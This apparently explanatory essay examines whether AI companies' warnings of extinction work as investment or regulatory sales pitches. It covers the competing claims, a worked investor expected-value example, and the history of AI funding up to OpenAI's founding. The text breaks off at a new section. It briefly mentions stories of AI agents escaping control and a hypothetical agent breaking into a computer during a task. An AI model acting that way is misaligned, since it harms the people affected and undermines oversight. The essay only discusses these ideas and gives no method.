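# Fear of AI as a fundraising narrative: the claim and the evidence on investment and timelines

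## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Since 2023, some of the people who build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that it could end human life. In March of that year, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking for an immediate pause on the development of more powerful systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both signed it. Their companies are frontier labs, meaning they train the most capable AI models.

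Investment continued alongside the warnings. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the odds of extinction within ten years above 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). About ten weeks later, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering (IPO) according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

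Many people suspect a connection. According to Axios, most readers saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of the share sale. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had earlier written about the one-sentence statement, arguing in the magazine Undark that "doomsaying is great marketing". The usual reply is that the people giving the warnings are sincere. That may well be true, but it does not answer Calo, who called most of the signers genuinely concerned. Much of the dispute over fear and money consists of such exchanges, in which each side defends a claim the other has not denied.

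### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, though definitions vary. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as systems that perform well across a wide range of tasks, as humans do, and reserves "superintelligence" for systems that surpass human thinking. Large surveys of AI researchers instead use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI is harder to achieve because it allows no exceptions and because a machine that matches people at ten times the cost would not qualify. A researcher can therefore consistently expect AGI in one decade and HLMI in a later one.

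An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Forecasters usually give the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. A timeline of 2035 therefore leaves a 50% chance that AGI arrives later or never, so reaching 2036 without AGI would not by itself prove the forecast wrong.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The second half of that definition comes from philosophy and includes a dystopia from which people could never recover. In the dispute over AI, most speakers mean extinction, and Swoboda and colleagues propose to use the term mainly in that sense. They also distinguish two routes to catastrophe: people could cause it by accident or malice, for example by using AI to design a pathogen, or an AI system could pursue goals of its own that conflict with human survival. Only the second route normally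 presupposes AGI or something beyond it, so a warning about AI-designed pathogens need not be a warning about AGI.

Hype means claims about a technology that run ahead of the evidence and attract attention or money. It can concern dangers as well as benefits. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which passes in a short cycle, from "deep hype", which keeps excitement and ambiguity alive long enough to draw continuous investment. AGI suits the longer kind, on this account, because its advocates can call it inevitable while leaving the date open. (Critics can spread hype too, if they take a company's inflated account of its product at face value and merely add that it is frightening. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel calls this criti-hype.)

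Whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence for it, not on how loudly it is made or how rich the speaker is. A forecast of AGI that sounded absurd in 2012 may have been too cautious, so the record of past forecasts is relevant to this dispute, as well as the money involved.

### Five claims under one name

The statement that "fear of AI is a sales pitch" can mean several things. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists ways in which talk of extinction may benefit technology companies: it can make their products look powerful, shape regulation, distract from disputes over copyright and surveillance, help with hiring, and encourage investment. These are different effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. For a test of the matter, five claims need separating:

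1. The promise of AGI attracts investment.
2. Fear of AGI attracts investment.
3. Fear of AGI wins rules that favour the companies already in the lead.
4. Fear of AGI draws attention away from harms that AI does now.
5. The people who warn do not believe what they say.

The promise of AGI and the fear of it are easy to conflate because a warning usually implies a promise. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that saying a technology can destroy civilisation certifies its power, and therefore its market value. If they are right about how investors interpret such warnings, investors are paying for power, and an optimistic essay about curing diseases might have persuaded them just as well. To establish that fear attracts investment, a critic has to show that a company raises more by calling its product powerful and dangerous than by calling it only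 powerful.

Confusing a warning's effect with the motive behind it does more damage to the discussion. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, discussed the case a month later in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). Without accusing Coxon of lying, he argues that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, and that Coxon's was part of the sale "intentional or not".

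Whether a warning about AI is sincere is a separate question from whether it attracts investment. Coxon had quit his job, and his post accused his former employer's industry of gambling with people's lives. Suppose he meant it, and a fund manager who read the post concluded that software capable of wiping out civilisation must also be capable of routine office work, and bought shares. Coxon's sincere warning would then have attracted investment. An executive might also feign alarm to impress investors who turn out not to care.

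The people who warn about AI can also include both sincere believers and opportunists. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, divided them into "Baptists", who preach the danger, and "Bootleggers", who exploit the panic. He is hostile to both groups, but his division allows that some believe the warnings. If the group is mixed, proof that one executive was cynical would be little evidence about an academic who signed the same statement.

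Whether AI is dangerous does not depend on whether the people warning about it are sincere or profit from the warnings. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the danger could be real whether or not talk of it is profitable. Yudkowsky and Soares are not neutral, since they want the race to superintelligence stopped, but they are right on this point of logic.

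### What each claim predicts

If the promise of AGI attracts investment, companies that aim at AGI should raise more than companies with similar sales and narrower aims, and do so before they have revenue to match. Their valuations should also rise when respected forecasters predict that AGI will arrive sooner. If investors instead respond to customers and contracts, funding should track revenue, and an AGI announcement with no product behind it should have little effect on it. The deep hype account also implies that funding continues even as hoped-for dates pass without results.

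If fear attracts investment, we should see at least three things that we would not expect otherwise. Warnings should cluster around fundraising. Companies that warn should raise more than similar companies that stay silent. Investors should also respond to the warnings themselves, not only to what they learn about the product.

Timing is the simplest of these to look up, but it easily misleads. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of AI, and argues that this was no coincidence. But if a company issues a prominent warning every month, any funding round it closes will come within about a month after a warning, whatever its motives. It is also easy to find an example that points the other way. Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace",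 an essay on how well things could go, came out in October 2024, when Anthropic was also seeking money. A proper test would count all the warnings and compare their frequency in the weeks before funding rounds with their frequency in other weeks.

Comparisons between companies have a different weakness, because there are only a handful of frontier labs, and they differ in their products, revenue and founders as well as in how much they warn. Warnings could also bring in money indirectly, even if fear persuaded no investor, by attracting talented staff who care about safety and who then build a better model that sells.

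Investors' response to warnings themselves is hard to isolate because warnings tend to arrive with other news, such as the announcement of the model that a lab is calling dangerous. Investors may also be reacting to a nearer danger than extinction. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, told Axios in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) that he worries far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures with financial consequences. Concern about such failures could explain a fall in share prices after a warning. A clean experiment would give two groups of investors the same description of a product's abilities, tell only one group about the danger, and compare how much each group offers to invest.

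Investment can also lead to warnings, or a third factor can lead to both. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, raised investment in AI and that the faster development then raised concern about extinction. In that case, warnings and investment would rise together even if no investor had ever heard a warning. A chart of the two over the same years therefore can't show whether warnings raised investment.

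The claim about rules has two contradictory versions. In one, companies spread fear to obtain heavy regulation that would shut out competitors. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) attributes this charge to people who want America to win the AI race, and reports that the investor David Sacks has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage. In the other, companies want light regulation. Calo suspects that talk of far-off threats leads to "easier rules they’d love to play by", since workshops and white papers on extinction cost far less than repairing the harm AI already does.

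If the heavy version is true, labs that warn about AI should lobby for licences and tests that a small rival could not afford. If the light version is true, they should welcome rules about hypothetical systems and resist rules about the products they sell today. If neither is true, their lobbying should look like that of labs that do not warn. A critic has to choose a version before looking at the record, because no behaviour could refute a claim that counts support for a strict law as a plot against rivals and opposition to the same law as proof that the warnings were empty.

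If fear of AGI crowds out concern about present harms, then press coverage, research money and legislation on matters such as bias, surveillance and lost jobs should shrink as talk of extinction grows, or at least grow more slowly than they otherwise would. Calo expects this because money and attention are finite. If he is wrong, the two kinds of concern could rise together, for instance because a legislator who starts to worry about AI worries about all its risks. Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into separate supposed effects, including investment, and ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from current harms. Even if the answer to all three were yes, that would not settle whether such talk helps companies raise money, because a company's warning can draw press coverage away from other subjects without bringing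 in any investment.

Insincerity is the hardest of the five to test, since nobody can observe a belief directly. If the warnings are insincere, they should stop once they harm the speaker's interests, and private letters and internal memos should be calmer than public speeches. People who mean what they say should sometimes act against their own interests, by resigning, delaying a product or giving up shares, and should have said much the same before they had anything to sell. Proposing only mild remedies is weaker evidence of insincerity. The New Republic argues that Amodei's proposals, such as transparency laws and research into how models work, are not those of someone who truly expects systems that could destabilise civilisation within a year or two. But the same article also describes a trap in which a company that stopped would lose its staff to competitors while China carried on, and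 a sincere person who believed in that trap might propose mild remedies too.

### The kinds of evidence

No single body of evidence covers all five claims. Most of the evidence records either statements or funding, but the dispute is about the link between the two.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' statements to funders and the public, 1980s to 2025 | Who promised or warned, when, and to which audience | Whether the speakers believed it, or whether their words moved any money |
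| Two cases from 2026: a restricted model and a stock market listing | The order of events, and what buyers had heard when they paid | What the same buyers would have paid without the warning |
| Funding data | How much money went to which companies, and when | Why investors sent it |
| Market studies | How prices moved just after a particular announcement | How much of the movement came from fear, if other news broke the same day |
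| Opinion surveys and experiments | How afraid the public is and, where researchers show a warning to one group only, what the warning changes | How professional investors behave |
| Expert forecasts of AGI | Whether people outside the companies expect what the companies describe | Whether those people are right |
| Old forecasts scored against results | Whether past expectations ran ahead of what AI went on to do, or behind it | Whether current forecasts will do better, or why anyone made them |

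Before a company can sell shares to the public in the United States, it must file a prospectus with the securities regulator, on a form called the S-1. The prospectus must disclose the risks to investors, as Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, both point out. Lawyers have reason to list anything that a disappointed shareholder might later complain of not having been told. A warning in a prospectus is therefore poor evidence that the company thinks warnings sell, and not much better evidence of what the founders fear. The parts a company writes by choice are more informative about both. Anthropic's filing includes a letter from the founders to prospective shareholders, which no rule obliged them to write.

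## How fear could bring in money, and why it might not

A founders' letter to shareholders mostly describes the future, because a young technology company has little else to offer investors. Sociologists have studied such descriptions since the 1990s, in a field called the sociology of expectations. They hold that promises about a technology help determine whether anyone builds it. Harro van Lente, whose work helped start the field, described a cycle that begins when somebody makes a broad promise. Funders, users and regulators take an interest and turn it into specific requirements, such as a milestone or a budget. Later they compare the results with the requirements, and the promoters strengthen, weaken or drop the promise. Success brings in more money and allies, and backers may forgive a shortfall if the promoters can explain it.

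None of this requires anyone to lie. Nobody can know how a new technology performs at scale until somebody has paid to build it at scale, so some belief has to come before the evidence. But the people with the money are not gullible either. Venture capitalists and industry analysts hear exaggerated claims for a living, and the consultants who prepare start-ups to meet analysts tell them to avoid phrases like "game changer". This gives one reason to think that a warning might persuade where a boast fails: people tend to trust a statement more when it seems to hurt the person making it. (The advantage would last only until investors came to hear warnings as boasts.)

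Most of the research on expectations concerns hope. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves extends it to dread in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper lists nine things about AGI that nobody knows. Four concern the technology itself: what the term means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and what it would be worth. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. Each unknown gives promoters more freedom in what they claim. Because "general" has no agreed meaning, investors can each imagine a different product. The paper contrasts AGI with insulin, which has one job, so everyone can see when it fails. Vague dates also help promoters, because no deadline can pass. On this account, hope speeds up funding, while dread holds the public's attention and makes the builders look like guardians. Dread can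 also create a second line of business. Sam Altman's company OpenAI makes AI, and his other company, Worldcoin, offers an identity system for a world full of it.

The paper is theoretical. Belsunces read and sorted statements by prominent advocates of AGI, but did not compare companies that use dread with companies that do not. It is also hard to think of anything an AI company could publish that would count against the theory, because a near date for AGI counts as urgency, a distant one counts as evasion, and both cheerful and gloomy essays fit. The paper also describes venture capital as an industry that likes risky bets with enormous pay-offs, which could explain the funding of AGI without dread.

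Other critics also think much of AI's appeal to investors comes from its promise. Jaffe, in *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*, quotes a description of the phrase "artificial intelligence" as "magic fairy dust" that brings in venture capital. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes that companies constantly assert that AGI is near and have made this "central to their sales pitch for investment". It adds that people who warn of extinction, like those who promote AI, support a picture of AI "with supreme capabilities", while the evidence of its limits gets less attention.

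### When the critics do the advertising

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour quotes Lee Vinsel's definition of criti-hype: "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers advertise, gives the example of software that supposedly detects people's emotions. A campaigner who warns that this software will manipulate whole populations has conceded that it works, and so helps the makers sell it for hiring and criminal investigations.

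Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* draws a parallel with social media. The journalist Joseph Bernstein argued that alarm over disinformation "supports Facebook's sales pitch", because a platform that seems able to swing a referendum would appeal to advertisers. Vinsel partly blames how critics choose their subjects. According to a commentary from NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, he finds that they react to product launches and industry forecasts without thinking much about how common the technology is.

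Seymour applies the word to two company insiders, Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, whose warnings in September 2026 prompted his article. This stretches its meaning, since the hype and the criticism now come from the same industry. He does not doubt that both men are sincere, but he objects on technical grounds that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, so to say its goals could turn against humanity is to credit it with a power it lacks. Someone who fears AI can reply that a system that reliably and skilfully acts as though it were pursuing a goal would do the same damage whether or not we call it a goal.

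A warning is criti-hype only if it repeats inflated claims about AI's power, and the two sides disagree about whether the claims are inflated. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), researchers who worry about extinction complain that their opponents use "criti-hype" and similar words in place of arguments. Some of the industry's opponents are also dissatisfied with the criti-hype charge. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer argue that calling doom talk advertising "falls woefully short" as a way to understand what AI companies are doing.

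The critics also tend to conflate several ways that fear could bring in money. These have different audiences and fail for different reasons, so they are easier to assess separately.

### Danger as a sign of power

In the simplest account, which many critics give, investors take AI's danger as proof of its power and invest because of that power. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, writes that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, on the reasoning that anything able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of escaping AI agents and civilisational disaster get press coverage and "impress potential investors". Serazio argues from share prices that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling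 the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than the ability to end history. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the claim of power itself. She told the BBC, in remarks repeated in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

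Ng adds a psychological mechanism that requires no plan or deceit. Someone makes a mild remark about danger, receives attention or praise, and then makes a stronger one. After a few rounds, the speaker feels bound to stay consistent with what he has already said. If investors' interest is among the rewards, it could make alarm grow even if everyone voicing it is sincere.

In most industries, though, danger lowers the value of a product. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford publishing a glossy report on the possibility that its pickup trucks will burst into flames. He uses the comparison to show how strange the AI companies' behaviour is. One reader replied that the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s knew their business posed grave risks to humanity and went to great lengths to conceal it. A burning truck is dangerous because somebody built it badly. For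 the first route to work, the danger has to come from the product's capability, and even then it may put buyers off. An AI agent that broke into a stranger's computer while running an errand would display skill, but a bank's lawyers would oppose using it.

AI companies do not use fear in their paid advertising. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Suggested uses included organising a book club and writing a child's fan letter. This is decent evidence that the companies do not expect fear to win over ordinary users. It is weaker evidence about investors, who might be impressed by capabilities that would alarm a parent.

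Most large AI companies don't talk about extinction. Meta, the French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek have built well-known models without making extinction part of their message, and Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, ridiculed the idea that AI could cause it. If such talk reliably raised money, we would expect companies that need money to have copied it. Mistral is a better example than Meta, because it is a start-up that depends on outside investors, while Meta can pay for AI out of its advertising profits, without venture capital.

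AI shares fell during the wave of warnings in September 2026. Lennard (2026) acknowledges this in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, while making the case against the companies. A few days of falling prices can have many causes, but critics who take rising prices as a sign that fear sells should count the fall as some evidence against that view.

### Missing out, or losing to a rival

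People also invest because they fear someone else will get there first. Hype makes an opportunity seem brief, which puts pressure on investors to commit before they have finished checking it. AI Now finds the same pressure in the idea that if one company does not build AGI, another will.

Governments hear a version of this argument in which the competitor is China. The AI Now Institute argues that warnings of catastrophe strengthen this version, because if AI is that dangerous, the United States must keep it out of Chinese hands. It sees this reasoning behind American export controls. It also points to the 1980s, when anxiety about Japan helped move a billion dollars of American public money into AI research. And it suspects that people who warn against AI end up encouraging others to adopt it. This would be a Streisand effect, named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit to suppress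 a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

Fear of missing out is the fear of being left behind while other people get rich. It depends on the prospect of profit and doesn't require a belief that the technology is dangerous. Investors crowded into internet shares in the late 1990s without believing that online shops were dangerous.

The argument about China works only if AI is dangerous in Chinese hands and safe in American ones. Many people who warn of extinction say it is dangerous whoever builds it, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A reader who believes them has no reason to fund an American lab so that it can beat a Chinese one, and has a strong reason to want both stopped. The two warnings therefore have opposite effects on investment, although critics usually group them together as doom.

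Lennard reports that Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown in AI development in September 2026. Calling for a slowdown is an odd way to hurry investors, though it could still have worked if they took it as a sign that the companies were close to their goal.

### The trusted steward

Seymour, in Jacobin, asks why people would keep building something they think has a 10% chance of killing everyone. He answers that "the risk is the justification", because if conscientious people don't build AI with proper constraints, worse people will build it without them. The danger then becomes a reason to back one particular company. Ng parodies the pitch in The Batch: "Unlike the dangerous AI products of my competitors, mine will be safe!"

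A reputation for care could win a lab contracts from hospitals or ministries that have to justify their choice of supplier. It could also attract staff, and investors who want to feel responsible. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, said in September 2026 that "most people could die", and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risk, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). If a lab gains from hiring such people, alarm about AI can help it without directly influencing investors.

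The history does not support the suspicion that AI companies invented the danger in order to offer protection from it. Yudkowsky and Soares write, in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, that academics and researchers with nothing to sell were giving these warnings years before the companies existed. They say they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Seymour agrees that fear of AI was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. Some of the most prominent people giving warnings still have no frontier lab to promote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal whose research underlies much of modern AI, has warned of the danger for years while the companies pressed on.

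The worry came first, which is good evidence that the companies did not make it up, but it could still help them raise money. If funders prefer founders who talk gravely about danger, sincere worriers will end up running well-funded companies without anyone pretending.

Newport rejects the role of steward. If the companies believe their warnings, he argues, the only moral response is to stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are profiting from the anxiety of millions of people, which he calls "doom trolling". His argument leaves out anyone who believes, as in Seymour's account, that stopping would only leave AI development to worse people. That belief is very convenient for anyone who wants to run an AI company, but people often hold convenient beliefs sincerely, so its convenience does not show that the companies disbelieve their own warnings.

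"Machines of Loving Grace," an optimistic essay, appeared while Anthropic was raising money in 2024, which counts against the idea that executives turn gloomy when they need cash. It is hardly evidence against the idea that investors want a careful steward, because investors who back a company to manage a dangerous technology will also want to hear about the profits. But fear may matter less to a company's appeal as a steward than it seems. A hospital that wants careful software wants it to keep records private and get doses right, and a company can promise that without warning of catastrophe.

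### Rules that shut out competitors

Fear might also persuade governments to pass rules that hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself. The Batch lists this first among the incentives to raise alarm. Ng, who says he strongly favours open source, accuses companies that train large models of pushing for rules that would heavily burden competitors, including those who publish their models for anyone to download.

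Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year. A lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it. The start-up would close or never open, and the lab's shares would be worth more because it faced less competition. But the lab would have profited from its warnings this way only if legislators acted because of them, the resulting law imposed costs that did not shrink for smaller companies, and the lab gained more from losing competitors than it spent on compliance.

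There is some evidence that fear of AI has influenced governments. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the words of an open letter on existential risk. Evidence for the later steps is thinner. AI Now, which is critical of the industry, describes the American government under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump as an "enabler" that used regulatory inaction, investment and executive power to push its own companies ahead. Such a government hampers Chinese rivals with export controls but leaves American start-ups alone.

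The strategy would also be risky. A company that tells legislators its product may kill everyone cannot control how they respond. Rules on the most powerful models apply first to the companies that train them, and frightened legislators might ban those models rather than license them. If an AI system does serious harm, the victims' lawyers can also cite the company's own warnings as evidence that it foresaw the harm.

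Some critics think fear helps AI companies keep money more than it helps them raise it. Lennard calls talk of existential risk a "highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, and notes that the warnings of September 2026 came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. A similar charge, about environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, appears in the BBC article that quoted Bender. If these critics are right, the companies gain as Calo suspected, by escaping the cost of cleaning up. Researchers have run experiments on whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms.

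### One investor's sum

The following arithmetic uses invented numbers to illustrate how much each part of the argument matters.

An investor is thinking of buying a stake in an AI lab. If AGI arrives and people survive it, the stake pays 50 times what it cost. If the lab turns out to be an ordinary, rather disappointing business, the investor gets back 0.8 times the cost. If humanity dies out, the stake pays nothing. At first the investor gives AGI a 5% chance and does not think about extinction, so the expected value of the stake, in multiples of its cost, is

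0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 3.26.

Then the lab's chief executive publishes a warning. The investor now gives AGI a 10% chance and extinction a 2% chance, which leaves 88% for the ordinary business:

0.10 × 50 + 0.02 × 0 + 0.88 × 0.8 = 5.70.

The stake has become far more attractive, even though the investor now thinks it might help kill everyone. If the warning also creates a 20% chance of regulation that would halve all returns, the expected value falls by a tenth, from 5.70 to 5.13. The result is very different if the investor accepts the danger but doesn't think AGI is any more likely than before.

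| What the investor believes | Chance of AGI | Chance of extinction | Chance that regulation halves returns | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 5% | 0% | 0% | 3.26 |
| AGI is likelier, and extinction is possible | 10% | 2% | 0% | 5.70 |
| The same, with possible regulation | 10% | 2% | 20% | 5.13 |
| AGI is no likelier, but extinction is possible | 5% | 2% | 0% | 3.24 |
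| The same, with possible regulation | 5% | 2% | 20% | 2.92 |

With the chance of AGI still at 5%, a 2% chance of extinction takes the value from 3.26 to 3.24. The possible regulation takes it down to 2.92, a loss about twenty times as large. This sounds monstrous, but it follows from how people choose between investments. Extinction wipes out every asset. A government bond is worth nothing if there is nobody left to collect on it, and the same goes for a farm or a bar of gold. An investor who avoids the AI lab and buys bonds has gained no protection. A 2% risk spread evenly over all outcomes lowers the expected value of everything by the same 2% and leaves the ranking as it was. (It might persuade someone to save less and take more holidays, which would hurt bonds as much as AI shares.)

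Extinction arguably belongs inside the AGI case, since AGI would cause it. If 2 of the 10 percentage points of AGI probability end in extinction, only the other 8 produce a return, and the expected value before regulation falls from 5.70 to 4.72, still well above 3.26.

The result depends far more on the chance of AGI. Even with the risks of extinction and regulation included, the warning makes the stake more valuable if it raises the investor's estimate from 5% to more than about 5.8%. Such a small change is enough because the potential pay-off is huge. A later shareholder, whose stake could grow only fivefold, would need the estimate to reach about 8%. If fear works as a pitch at all, it should therefore work better on early backers than on people who buy shares once the company is enormous.

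The argument depends on whether a warning changes what investors believe AI can do. A warning from Coxon might, because he may have seen models that outsiders have not, and he gave up his job before he spoke. An investor could reasonably treat his alarm as evidence of how advanced the work is. A fund that has tested the product and read the customer contracts would learn less from such a warning.

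## What AI developers told funders and the public, 1980s to 2025

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build Fifth Generation computers, meant to reason from large stores of knowledge, translate between languages and hold a conversation. It spent about $400 million. Researchers abroad used the announcement to ask their own governments for money. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued in a 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, that Japan would take the lead in computing, and with it much of America's economic power, unless the United States started its own programme.

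In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing programme, on which it spent about $1 billion over the next decade. It promised the armed forces a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic co-pilot for fighter planes and a system to help admirals manage a battle. Britain started the £350 million Alvey Programme the same year, with £200 million from the government and the rest from industry.

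The results disappointed all three countries. Japanese engineers built working computers, but hardly anyone wanted them because ordinary commercial machines improved so fast. In 1992 the ministry offered to give the software away. DARPA cut its AI spending in the late 1980s and gave up on the self-driving vehicle. Alvey got British universities and companies working together, but British computer makers kept falling further behind foreign ones.

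Fear of a rival has raised large sums for AI before. People asked Congress for a billion dollars because they worried that Japan would build thinking machines, not because such machines might kill everyone. Japan was weaker than it looked, but that made little difference because both governments had spent most of the money by the time anyone could tell.

### DeepMind's first backers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, at a time when most researchers avoided the term. Their early investors included people who had been thinking about AGI partly because it scared them. The philosopher Émile Torres tells the story in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. In 2010 Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the promise and perils of AGI whose founders included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter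 Thiel. Hassabis then went to Thiel's mansion and asked for support, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who considers AGI by far the biggest risk of this century, invested the following year.

Legg shared the fear, and in 2011 he called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" on LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky had created. This would have done little as a sales pitch, since many of the site's readers already agreed with him.

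DeepMind's early funding is good evidence that fear of AGI can attract investment, though indirectly. Yudkowsky's warnings had brought together a few rich people who took AGI seriously when almost no ordinary investor did, and Altman later wrote that Yudkowsky "helped DeepMind get funding". Some of them concluded that somebody would build AGI anyway, so it should be somebody careful. Torres criticises this reasoning, comparing it to drilling a hole in a boat and then demanding to be made captain. The sums were small, however, and few investors were like Jaan Tallinn. Thiel invested less than a five-hundredth of what Microsoft would put into OpenAI in 2019.

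### What OpenAI's founders told each other

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. In May 2026 a jury rejected his claims because he had sued too late. The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so its verdict does not show whether the founders meant what they said in 2015.

The lawsuit made many private emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects most of the important ones. The emails show what the founders chose to tell each audience, but not whether that message brought in the money, unless the funder also wrote down why they paid. Both sides also had an interest in which emails became public. OpenAI (2024) published its batch to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself.

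Altman's first email on the subject, from May 2015, combines a fear of AI with a fear that Google would develop it first. He had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". By June he was proposing to build "the first general AI", with safety as a basic requirement. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* reports that in October he suggested Musk start with a commitment of $100 million. A month later Musk offered his time as well, and privately gave Altman his fear of AI as the reason. If he really believed that AI might be the "biggest near-term existential threat", he wrote, "action should follow belief".

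Musk told much the same story in court. He testified that AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's origin to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him a "specieist" for putting humans before machines (Fortune, 2026). He also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His testimony matches the emails, though a litigant's memory of events eleven years earlier is weak evidence by itself.

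In the emails, OpenAI's founders wrote more often, and more heatedly, about the men who might own AI than about AI that might escape control. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind, which Google had bought two years before, was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other founders, wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one, and in the same email they told Musk that his own terms could make him the dictator.

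For the public they prepared something gentler. Musk wanted the launch announcement to make ordinary people "root for us to succeed", and he wanted a larger sum in it. A figure of $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he proposed to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not. He also wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented researchers. Its opening lines promised to benefit humanity, free from any duty to make money, and did not mention extinction. (The promise of openness had a recruiting purpose too. Sutskever wrote within a month of the launch that OpenAI could stop sharing its science as AGI came closer, although sharing was "definitely the right strategy" for hiring in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup".)

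As a non-profit, OpenAI raised roughly $130 million, or 13% of the $1 billion its founders had announced. According to Fortune (2024), less than $45 million came from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. PBS News, reporting from the trial, put Musk's total at about $38 million.

### From donors to investors

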